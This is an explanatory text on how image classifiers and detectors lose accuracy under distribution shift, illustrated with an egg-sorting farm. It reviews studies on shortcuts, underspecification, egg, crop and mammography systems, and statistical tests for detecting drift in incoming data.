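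Some shortcuts are invisible to people, such as the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 compression settings. They then varied how often photographs got their category's setting rather than a random one. The stronger this link between category and compression, the more the trained network relied on compression. When the link was strong, the network's accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same artificial link.

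Such links also arise by accident. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The farm could easily create such a link if its staff photographed most of the cracked eggs in a separate session, with another camera or at a lower image quality. The network could then learn to tell the sessions apart instead of detecting cracks. The held-out eggs would come from the same two sessions, so the test score would look excellent, and someone looking through the photographs would probably notice nothing odd.

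### Equal scores, different answers

Several rules can fit the training photographs equally well. The table shows three that a network might learn (all invented, and assuming that cracks in brown shells photograph as thin pale lines):

| Rule | First flock's brown eggs | Sound blue egg | Cracked white egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any patch that isn't brown is dirt, and a thin pale line is a crack | Right | Dirty (wrong) | Dirty (wrong) |
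| A thin line paler than the shell is a crack, and a patch darker than the shell is dirt | Right | Sound (right) | Sound (wrong) |
| A break in the shell is a crack, and anything stuck to it is dirt | Right | Sound (right) | Cracked (right) |

No test on the first flock's eggs can tell these rules apart. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The model the farm gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that sets both the network's starting values and the order of the training photographs.

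Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the held-out score. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reflect a doctor's judgement, so a network has to use them to get the best possible score, and retraining it won't help. With underspecification, a good rule may be available, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10. The two versions fit the early counts equally well, but at the peak, the first has about 23% of the population infected at once and the second about 40%.

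They found the same thing in image networks. They trained one network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The copies differed much less under some other changes, such as brighter images. In a second test, they compared ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the seed. These varied more on images from a type of camera missing from training than on the standard test. This evidence is weaker because it includes only 287 images from the new camera, though the difference was larger than the small sample would easily explain.

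Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the exercise with 278 small language-type networks. They first trained each network on artificial statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, then trained it to work out angles between pairs of cities. In each example for this second task, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. After the first stage, the networks' scores were within 5% of one another. After the second, most did well on new questions of the same kind, but on questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%. Picking the networks with the best first-stage scores hardly helped, since only two of the top 27 were among those 15. The experiment was small and artificial, so it is hard to say how wide the range would be for an egg sorter.

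If the farm trained its classifier twice on the same 50,000 photographs, both versions might get 2% of brown eggs wrong but sort blue eggs quite differently. Testing both on a tray of labelled blue eggs might show which was better for the neighbour's crates, but testing them on another 10,000 brown eggs would not.

### Egg detectors that learned "not grade A"

A study of real eggs, *Color Computer Vision and Artificial Neural Networks for the Detection of Defects* (Patel, McClendon and Goodrum, 1998), shows both problems, a rule that was too broad and a rule that did not transfer. The University of Georgia researchers shone a lamp through each egg and photographed it in colour. For red, green and blue, a program counted how many pixels had each level of brightness, and the network received only these counts. It therefore had information about how much of each shade an egg showed, but not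 about where the shade was or what shape a crack had.

The team trained three networks, one each to detect blood spots, dirt stains and cracks. Each was trained on eggs with its defect and on grade A eggs, which are fit for ordinary sale. The blood-spot data, for example, contained 180 eggs with blood spots and 180 grade A eggs. Half were used for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop training, and a quarter for the final test. In the final tests, the blood-spot network classified 91.1% of eggs correctly, the crack network 96.7% and the dirt network 97.8%.

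A working machine would have to run every egg past all three, so Patel and colleagues tried each network on eggs with the other defects. A dirt-stained egg with no blood spot should get "no blood spot" from the blood-spot network. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Network | Cracked eggs | Dirt-stained eggs | Blood-spot eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-spot detector | 71.7% | 25.0% | (its own defect) |
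| Crack detector | (its own defect) | 82.8% | 22.8% |
| Dirt detector | 95.6% | (its own defect) | 61.7% |

Each detector answers yes or no, so guessing would give a yes 50% of the time. The blood-spot detector reported blood in three out of four dirty eggs, and the crack detector reported cracks in more than three out of four eggs with blood spots. According to the team, the networks were telling grade A eggs from defective ones without separating one defect from another. Checking only for "not grade A" is a shortcut that works as long as every defective egg in the data has the same defect.

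The dirt detector was right on almost all the cracked eggs, and the crack detector on most of the dirty ones, so the networks had learned a mixture of the intended rule and the broad one, in different proportions. The dirt detector also called 62 of the 180 grade A eggs in the blood-spot data dirty, although grade A was one of the two kinds it had trained on. This was an early hint of trouble with eggs from other batches.

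The team then retrained each network with the other defects as negative examples, so the blood-spot network's training set now included cracked, dirty and grade A eggs as well as bloody ones. On eggs from the same source, the retrained networks scored 90.0% for blood spots, 95.6% for dirt and 88.9% for cracks. The team also tested them on 200 new eggs of each kind from a second poultry house. The blood-spot detector still did fairly well, classifying between 79% and 94.5% of each kind correctly. The crack detector found only 63.0% of the cracked eggs. The dirt detector found 57.5% of the dirty eggs and misclassified 77 of the 200 grade A eggs as dirty. The paper does not describe how the two houses' eggs differed, so it is unclear which features the networks relied on.

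Finally, Patel and colleagues trained on eggs from both houses in equal numbers. The detectors scored 92.8% for blood spots, 87.8% for cracks and 85.0% for dirt. Compared with the simpler first task of separating one defect from grade A, these results were about 9 points worse for cracks, about 13 points worse for dirt and slightly better for blood spots. By the team's calculations, all three detectors would still have met US grading rules.

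Training on both houses helped, but it is hard to say how much. The final training sets were twice as large as the earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from having more eggs. The eggs for the final check also came from the same two houses. Nobody tested the networks on eggs from a third house, which is the test that would matter to a farmer buying the machine. Later egg detectors use whole photographs instead of pixel counts, but they too must handle eggs from farms outside their training data.

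### Why there is no error message

Software usually reports an error when it can't carry out a step, for example when a file is damaged or the camera is unplugged. A photograph of a duck egg is an ordinary file of the right size, so the program processes it without an error. Softmax returns three shares that add up to one, and the arm moves on time. The output, "sound, 94%", is the same as the program gives for thousands of brown eggs an hour.

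The daily totals may not reveal the problem either. Suppose 300 of the 15,000 eggs an hour are duck eggs, and the classifier sorts the rest perfectly. If it labels every duck egg sound, the proportion of sound eggs rises from 92.0% to 92.2%. If it labels them all dirty, the dirty proportion rises from 3% to 4.9%, which a farmer would notice but might well blame on a wet week. If a person still fills the boxes, they would spot a white egg among brown ones, but they could much more easily miss a cracked blue egg among blue ones.

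The plankton study by Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The classifiers put most of each unfamiliar kind into one or a few known classes, rather than spreading it evenly over all of them. For example, they classified images of bivalves, such as clams and mussels, mainly as gastropods, or snails. A biologist reading the counts would see a believable rise in snails, which could look like a population boom if the error were large enough.

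One safeguard is to send every egg below, say, 90% confidence to a person. This would catch some of the unfamiliar eggs but miss those with a confident wrong label, such as a duck egg mislabeled at 94% confidence. Chen and colleagues consider confident errors more harmful than uncertain ones because a screening system passes them on without review.

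## How much accuracy is lost when the surroundings change

The farm's 2% error rate applies only to eggs like those of the first flock. Several research groups have measured how well a system performs when it is trained under one set of conditions and tested under another. One group worked with cracked eggs on a line that, like the farm's, carries up to 15,000 eggs an hour.

### Cracked eggs from three cities

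Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Cracked Eggs Using a Multi-Domain Training Method*, photographed 800 eggs from three Chinese cities. They sorted the images into five sets, or domains:

| Domain | Origin | Eggs | Camera | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wuhan | Washed | Laboratory box | 289 |
| 2 | Wuhan | Unwashed | Production line | 1,902 |
| 3 | Wuhan | Washed | Production line | 1,319 |
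| 4 | Qingdao | Unwashed | Production line | 2,577 |
| 5 | Nanyang | Unwashed | Production line | 473 |

Images from the laboratory box usually show one still egg, while images from the line usually show 9 to 12 eggs blurred by movement. The team trained only on the Wuhan images and kept the Qingdao and Nanyang images for testing.

Their software was a detector, not a classifier like the farm's. YOLOv5, a widely used network, draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives the box a label and a confidence. Detectors are usually scored by *mean average precision*, or mAP. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the box a person drew by at least half. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it found.

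Suppose there are four cracked eggs, and the detector draws five boxes labelled "cracked". In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first and second eggs, and 3/4 when it finds the third, because one of the four boxes so far is wrong. It never finds the fourth egg, which counts as 0. The mean of these four values, 0.69, is the average precision for cracked eggs, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all the classes. A perfect detector scores 1. Missed eggs, badly placed boxes and false alarms all lower mAP, so an mAP of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of eggs got the right label.

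These are the mAP scores on the two unfamiliar cities. YOLOv8 is a later version of the same detector.

| Training images | YOLOv5 on Qingdao | YOLOv8 on Qingdao | YOLOv5 on Nanyang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory box, washed | 0.006 | 0.218 | 0.000 |
| Line, unwashed | 0.786 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Line, washed | 0.229 | 0.844 | 0.800 |
| Laboratory box + line, unwashed | 0.847 | not reported | 0.871 |
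| Both line sets | 0.856 | not reported | 0.854 |
| Laboratory box + line, washed | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.879 |
| All three | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.373 |

The 0.229 needs a caution. The published table ticks the unwashed line images for 0.786, but the tick for 0.229 sits under the laboratory box, which already has a row. Only elimination assigns it to the washed line images. The paper's other two tables list the training sets in a different order, so the two figures may have changed places. (The paper also describes its precision measure as accuracy "in identifying cottonseeds", presumably a leftover from another project.)

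The most dramatic figure, 0.006, means that the detector found about six in every thousand of the objects it should have found. It is hard to interpret because the city, the washing, the movement and the number of eggs per picture all changed at once. An egg that shares the picture with ten others presumably looks much smaller than one alone in a box, so the detector may have missed the eggs entirely. That failure differs from passing a cracked egg as sound, and staff would spot it within a minute. The laboratory set was also tiny. Each line set, at nine or more eggs per image, held at least 40 times as many views of eggs.

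The cleanest comparison is between the unwashed line images from Wuhan and those from Qingdao, which differ mainly in the eggs. YOLOv5 scored 0.786 and YOLOv8 0.831. But the paper gives no score for a detector trained on Qingdao eggs, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the change of city and how much from Qingdao eggs being hard to judge.

### Does training on the most different pair work best?

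Cheng and colleagues concluded that a detector generalises best when its training sets differ as much as possible. They measured the differences with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares the average features of two sets of images, and scaled it so that the largest value was 1. The laboratory box and washed line images were furthest apart, at 1.0. The laboratory box and unwashed line images scored 0.94, and the two line sets scored 0.55. They argue that a network trained on two very different sets keeps the features common to both, and that adding a third set similar to one of the others makes training harder but adds little new information.

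The results fit this only loosely. On Nanyang eggs, the three pairs ranked in order of distance. On Qingdao eggs, the closest pair, the two line sets, came second. The gaps between pairs were at most 0.025, while switching from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 raised the score for the washed line images from 0.229 to 0.844. The paper reports one score for each setting and no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.02 would hold with a different random seed.

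Small gaps are even less trustworthy because the images show few different eggs. The team took frames from hours of video at fixed intervals, and the four line sets contain 6,271 images with 9 to 12 eggs in each, so the average egg appears some 70 to 90 times. If the 800 eggs were spread evenly over the five sets, the 2,577 Qingdao images would show only about 160 different eggs. For a simple percentage near 85%, measured on 160 eggs, the margin of error would be five to six points either way. mAP isn't a simple percentage, but the comparison gives an idea of the scale.

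The 0.373 for training on all three sets is odder. Precision was 0.242 and recall was 1.00, so the detector missed nothing, but about three in four of its boxes were wrong. Training on the two line sets alone had given 0.854 on the same eggs, and the third set added only 289 laboratory images, about 8% of the combined total. The same detector design with the same training images scored 0.819 on Qingdao. According to the paper, scores on unfamiliar eggs fluctuated during some of the training runs, and the team always tested the network as it was at the end of training. The 0.373 may therefore come from an unstable run that ended at a bad point, rather than from the more varied training images.

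*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives two reasons to doubt a general rule against pooling. It argues that a method for coping with new domains is incomplete unless it includes a way of choosing which version of the model to keep. Also, in its comparison of nine methods on seven datasets, ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best specialised methods. The paper didn't test whether to leave a domain out, so it doesn't directly refute Cheng and colleagues.

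In every column of the table, training on the laboratory images alone gave the worst results by a wide margin, and training on any two sets gave better results than training on any one. Patel and colleagues' much older egg detectors also did better after training on two poultry houses.

### A harder exam or a worse student

A low score in new conditions can mean that the model transfers badly, or that the new material is harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), an early collection of ten real-world test problems, shows how to separate the two. One of the problems is finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are hard to pick out wherever the model was trained.

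The team therefore compared two models on the same North American photographs. The model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6%, and the model whose training set also included some North American fields scored 63.3%. The difference, 13.7 percentage points, is the loss from the change of region. Comparing the 49.6% with a score on European photographs would have combined that loss with the difference in difficulty between the two sets of photographs.

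WILDS also examined records of people stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon, where the task was to predict whether they had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between parts of the city. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gaps, so distribution shift was not the cause. WILDS suggests that noisier data for those groups may be the cause, possibly because of biased policing.

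Suppose the sorter gets 2% of its own farm's eggs wrong and 10% of a neighbour's. If a second sorter trained on the neighbour's eggs would still get 8% of them wrong, because cracks are hard to see in those shells, the shift accounts for only two of the eight extra points. The farmer loses money on all eight, but retraining could remove only those two.

Accuracy drops clearly on all ten WILDS problems, but the team chose them for that reason and left out problems where a real change in conditions made little difference. The collection therefore shows that large losses happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

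### New varieties, new years and new fields

Several things changed at once in the egg study. Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, changed them one or two at a time. They trained a detector from the same YOLO family to find the flowers and pods of cowpea, a legume, in field photographs from two sites in California, Davis and Kearney, over two growing seasons. The table gives mAP as a percentage:

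| What was new in the test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Plant variety | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Year (trained on 2022, tested on 2023) | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| Year (trained on 2023, tested on 2022) | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Site (trained on Davis, tested on Kearney) | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| Site (trained on Kearney, tested on Davis) | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Site and variety (Davis to Kearney) | 50.6 | 53.8 |
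| Site and variety (Kearney to Davis) | 60.8 | 45.0 |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on new cowpea varieties, but by between 9 and 25 points in a new year or at a new site. Even if plant varieties correspond to strains of hen, the small drop for new varieties may not carry over to a farm that changes its flock but keeps its camera. Each season's photographs from each site covered between 48 and 101 varieties, so adding one more was a small change. The farm trained its system on a single flock, and a white-egg strain would differ more from those training photographs than any new cowpea variety did from the others.

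The loss also depends on the direction of the move. For flowers, a detector trained at Davis lost 24.6 points at Kearney, but one trained at Kearney lost only 9.0 at Davis. For pods, the loss was larger from Kearney to Davis. Adding new varieties to a change of location didn't always increase the loss. For pods, a detector moved from Davis to Kearney scored slightly better on new varieties than on familiar ones, but this difference may be chance, since scores for the same kind of test varied by several points between runs.

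Kamangir and colleagues also measured how much the photographs had changed, combining brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise with features that a separate image network extracted. The measure separated harmless changes from harmful ones, since it barely rose for new varieties, but it did not predict the size of a loss. For flowers, the change from Kearney to Davis was nearly four times as large as the change from 2022 to 2023, but the loss was 9.0 points, compared with 10.6 for the change of year.

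### Losses that grow with time

Every system has to cope with change over time. *Wild-Time* (2022) gathered seven datasets that change naturally over the years, and researchers have since used its approach to measure how models get worse over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of network on data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. One of their three tasks was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013.

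Convolutional networks, which recognize images by combining small local details, were the most accurate on portraits from the periods they had trained on, at up to 92.8%, but averaged about 79% on later portraits. The accuracy of a much simpler network that ignores the layout of the picture fell only from 69.3% to about 62%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the details that best separate the classes in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to go out of date. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after launch.

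A model that loses less accuracy isn't necessarily more accurate. Averaged over all the later years, the convolutional networks were about 17 points ahead of the simple one. Their advantage disappeared only for the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing. A farm that retrains every 60 weeks should probably still choose the more accurate network, but one that plans to go ten years without retraining its sorter has more reason to worry about how quickly accuracy falls.

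Performance on the other two tasks declined quite differently. When the networks predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, the closest-fitting ones again lost the most. When they sorted scientific abstracts into subjects, almost all of them started with a score (a ranking measure, not plain accuracy) between 97% and 98% and lost only about three points over 25 years. All the networks for this task used the output of the same pretrained language model, which already separated the subjects well.

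Some of the accuracy loss that looks like ageing may come from harder material, as with the wheat. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), which applied new measures to Wild-Time data, reports that the classes overlap more in later years, and that the persistent gap between old and new periods often reflects a delay in adapting rather than a complete failure to generalise. The loss also seems to depend on whether the test data is earlier or later than the training data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), language models did better on text from years close to their training data, and did worse on later text than on equally distant earlier text. A test on last year's eggs could therefore overestimate accuracy on next year's.

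### A software upgrade in Scotland

Equipment can change while the people, the task and the model stay the same. Researchers ran a commercial AI program over breast X-rays from 55,916 routine screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019. The program scores each visit between 0 and 1 and recommends calling the woman back for more tests if the score passes a threshold. Its developers had trained and tested it on X-rays from several makes of machine, including an older machine from the manufacturer that supplied Grampian.

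At the preset threshold of 0.1117, the program would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had called back. The developers used local data to raise the threshold to 0.2938, and the researchers then noticed that the recall rate jumped on particular dates, which differed from machine to machine. The image files showed that the jumps happened because the manufacturer had upgraded the software on four of the five X-ray machines. The program's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. The AI program had not changed, and the first human reader was about as accurate as before.

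The program still usually gave higher scores to women with cancer than to healthy women, but the upgrade had raised scores overall, so many more healthy women passed the threshold. With separate thresholds for the old software (0.2712) and the new (0.4319), the recall rate fell to 13.0%, and the program would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers in the test data. The first human reader had flagged 261, with a recall rate of 5.4%.

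In this case nearly all the lost accuracy was due to false alarms. At the preset threshold the program flagged 298 of the 303 cancers, so a report that counted only the cancers caught would have made it look better than before. An egg sorter could fail the same way after a camera update, catching every crack but sending a third of sound eggs to the cracked lane.

Other screening programmes have had similar experiences. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which Google's program read live cases at 12 British sites without affecting any decisions. The program had done well on 115,973 earlier mammograms, but the trial revealed a distribution shift that the researchers had to correct with new thresholds. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that giving each of three devices its own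 threshold cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

### Accuracy on the line

A farm could predict its own loss of accuracy if such losses followed a pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found such a pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, tested each on familiar and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line explained over 99% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected imitation of it. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98%. Larger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind moved a model only along the line.

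The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve below it. For example, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which two classes of equal size form round clouds of points with the same spread, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the centre of each cloud from the boundary. Suppose new conditions multiply the distance between the centres by α, which is less than 1, and the spread by γ, which is greater than 1. The number of standard deviations is then multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, which gives a straight line with that slope. The clouds may also drift in a random direction, but when each input has thousands of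 features, that direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary, so the drift barely changes accuracy.

With a slope of 0.7, which the paper uses in a simulation, the model gives these results:

| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 98.0% | 92.5% | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

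The classifier that is more accurate on the original data is also more accurate on the new data. According to the Max Planck Institute's page, rankings carry over in the same way between standard test sets. But the slope relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data is different for each shift, and measuring it takes labelled data from the new conditions.

The pattern also has clear exceptions. On images of breast tissue from a hospital missing from training, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. When plain random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise followed the same statistical pattern as the photographs, as the cloud model would predict. In *Self-supervised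 Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), accuracy on the main test set had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on close copies of it, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult pictures.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on the breast-tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For almost every network, more passes made it slightly better on the familiar hospitals and worse on the new one. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this because of how they picked their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the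 models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared and the points spread out vertically, as in an earlier study.

Shortcuts can make a network less accurate on new eggs as it becomes more accurate on familiar ones. If relying on shell colour raised the farm's score on brown eggs even slightly, longer training would make the network rely on colour more, and its errors on blue eggs would rise. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The farm has some of both, since two human graders may disagree about a faint line and every photograph includes the belt.

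### Why there is no standard discount

In nearly all these studies, systems did worse away from their training conditions, so a held-out score usually overstates accuracy in new surroundings. The table tries three possible standard corrections, such as "take off ten points" or "double the errors", on results reported as plain accuracy. The results include a well-known case that Cheng and colleagues cite, in which a network recognised crop diseases almost perfectly but did worse on photographs from other sources.

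| Task and change | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases, other sources of photographs | 99.3% | 31.4% | 68 | 68% | about 100 |
| Breast tissue, new hospital (WILDS) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 23 | 25% | 4.4 |
| Yearbook portraits, later years, convolutional network | 92.8% | about 79% | 14 | 15% | 2.9 |
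| Yearbook portraits, later years, simple network | 69.3% | about 62% | 7 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Completing computer code, new projects (WILDS) | 75.4% | 67.9% | 7.5 | 10% | 1.3 |

The values in each of the last three columns vary widely. The smallest multiplier would raise the farm's mistakes from 300 an hour to about 370. The largest would raise them to 30,000, which is impossible because the belt carries only 15,000 eggs an hour. The two yearbook rows involve the same portraits and the same passage of time but show different losses, so the loss also depends on which features the model learned, how varied its training data were and where its thresholds sit. Averaging published studies wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because researchers tend to study shifts that cause trouble.

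Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, for example from how confident the model is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether ten of them could at least rank models correctly on 29 shifted datasets. Many did well on photographs with artificial damage such as added noise, but on most datasets where the shift came from how people had collected the pictures, fewer than half did. A neighbour's eggs under a different lamp are more like the second kind of shift, so the farm would have to grade some of those eggs by hand to learn how much accuracy the system had lost.

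## Detecting a change in the stream of inputs

A drift alarm compares recent photographs of eggs with older ones and sends a warning when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't require anyone to grade the eggs, which nobody could do by hand at 15,000 an hour. It detects only that the eggs have changed, which may or may not mean that the sorter is making more mistakes.

The farm could build one in six steps:

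1. Pick a reference sample, such as the 10,000 held-out photographs of the first flock's eggs.
2. Collect a window of recent photographs, say the last 500 eggs on the belt.
3. Reduce each photograph to one or a few numbers, called features. The average lightness of the shell would do, or the three shares from the sorter's final layer.
4. Calculate a distance between the reference numbers and the recent ones.
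5. Compare the distance with a threshold, chosen so that unchanged eggs would rarely exceed it.
6. If the distance is over the threshold, notify a person, who looks at the eggs and decides what to do.

The reference sample affects which changes the farm detects. If the farm compares new eggs with last week's, it can miss a slow change, such as shells fading as a flock ages, because the reference eggs have faded too. If it compares them with photographs of the first flock's eggs, the alarm goes off whenever the hens get old.

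The changes an alarm can detect also depend on the features it tracks. An alarm that tracks only lightness will miss a run of cracked eggs, and one that tracks only the sorter's output will miss duck eggs if the sorter labels them "sound" with the same confidence as brown ones. No feature of the photographs will reveal concept drift.

### Four ways to compare two sets of eggs

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* works on one feature at a time. For any lightness z, let F(z) be the share of eggs no lighter than z. The test looks for the z where the old and new shares are furthest apart:

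D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In Sirri and colleagues' data, the average lightness of strain A's eggs rose from 57.6 to 60.6 as the hens aged. If lightness follows a bell curve, about 72% of the young hens' eggs score below 59.5, but only 38% of the old hens' eggs do, so D is about a third. With m reference eggs and n recent ones, the usual 5% threshold is roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 0.10 for 10,000 reference eggs and 200 recent ones. D is above this threshold, so the alarm would go off.

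The threshold shrinks as the samples grow, so with enough data the test detects differences too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring. Half of a bank's 100,000 customers are men when it builds its model, and a later group of 100,000 is 50.5% men. The test reports a change because the p-value is 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 700 tries.

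Banks more often use the *population stability index*. They sort customers into groups and compare each group's share when the model was built, q, with its share now, P:

PSI = Σ (P − q) · ln(P / q)

Suppose the share of eggs that the sorter labels cracked rises from 5% to 10%, while sound eggs fall from 92% to 87% and dirty ones stay at 3%. The cracked eggs add 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035, to the index, and the sound ones add 0.003, totalling about 0.037. By the usual rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change and a value over 0.25 means a substantial one. (*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2.) The share of cracked eggs can therefore double without the rule classing it as a substantial change.

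The rule also ignores sample size, which is the main complaint of du Pisanie and colleagues. They describe how to set a threshold by simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of windows from the reference shares, calculates the index for each, and finds the value that only 5% of them exceed. For three classes and a one-hour window of 15,000 eggs, that value is about 0.0004, so an index of 0.037 is very strong evidence of a change. For a window of 150 eggs it is about 0.04, so 0.037 could be chance. The index also becomes infinite when a group is empty in one sample but not in the other. If the farm had a colour group for blue shells and the reference sample contained none, a single blue egg would make the index infinite.

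*Maximum mean discrepancy*, which the study of cracked eggs from three cities used to compare its sets of photographs, can handle many features at once. It needs a similarity score for any two photographs, equal to 1 when their features are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. Then:

MMD² = average similarity among old photographs + average similarity among new photographs − 2 × average similarity between old and new

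If nothing has changed, an old egg resembles a new egg as much as it resembles another old one, and the measured difference between the old and new sets is close to zero. To decide what counts as a large difference, the program pools the old and new photographs, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a bigger value. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since a set of 10,000 photographs contains about 50 million pairs.

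The remaining method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, as described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). You label equal numbers of old and new photographs "old" and "new", shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and test it on the rest. If the eggs haven't changed, its accuracy on n test photographs will be close to the 50% expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test photographs, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

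With this method, staff can look at the photographs the classifier was most confident were new. Seeing that most of them show white eggs is more useful to a farmer than a p-value. But the method works poorly when only a few eggs have changed. Suppose 2% of the new photographs show an unmistakably different egg and the rest look the same as before. The best possible classifier answers "new" for that 2% and "old" for everything else, so it is right about all the old photographs and 2% of the new ones, or 51% overall. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with a 90% chance of detecting that one-point improvement over guessing needs about 21,000 test photographs, half of them new, in addition to those used for training.

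### An early comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, pitted these kinds of tests against one another, apart from the stability index. They used two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and the other the CIFAR-10 photographs, and altered the test pictures on purpose. They added noise, rotated and shifted the pictures, or removed part of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the pictures, and the windows held between 10 and 10,000. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a change, averaged over all the alterations, with a 5% significance level:

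| Method | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a trained classifier's class shares | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall, and one of the easiest, reuses the classifier already in service and runs a separate test on the probability it assigns to each class. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction. They were surprised that such a crude correction did about as well as testing all the features jointly.

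The tests did much worse when only a small share of the pictures had changed. With 100 pictures, the best method detected 64% of the changes that affected every picture but only 25% of those that affected one picture in ten. Even with 10,000 pictures, it missed a third of the changes that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that scoring pictures one at a time may work better when few of them have changed.

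Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one trial, the reference pictures showed household objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The tests flagged the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The tests also found a difference between the original training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

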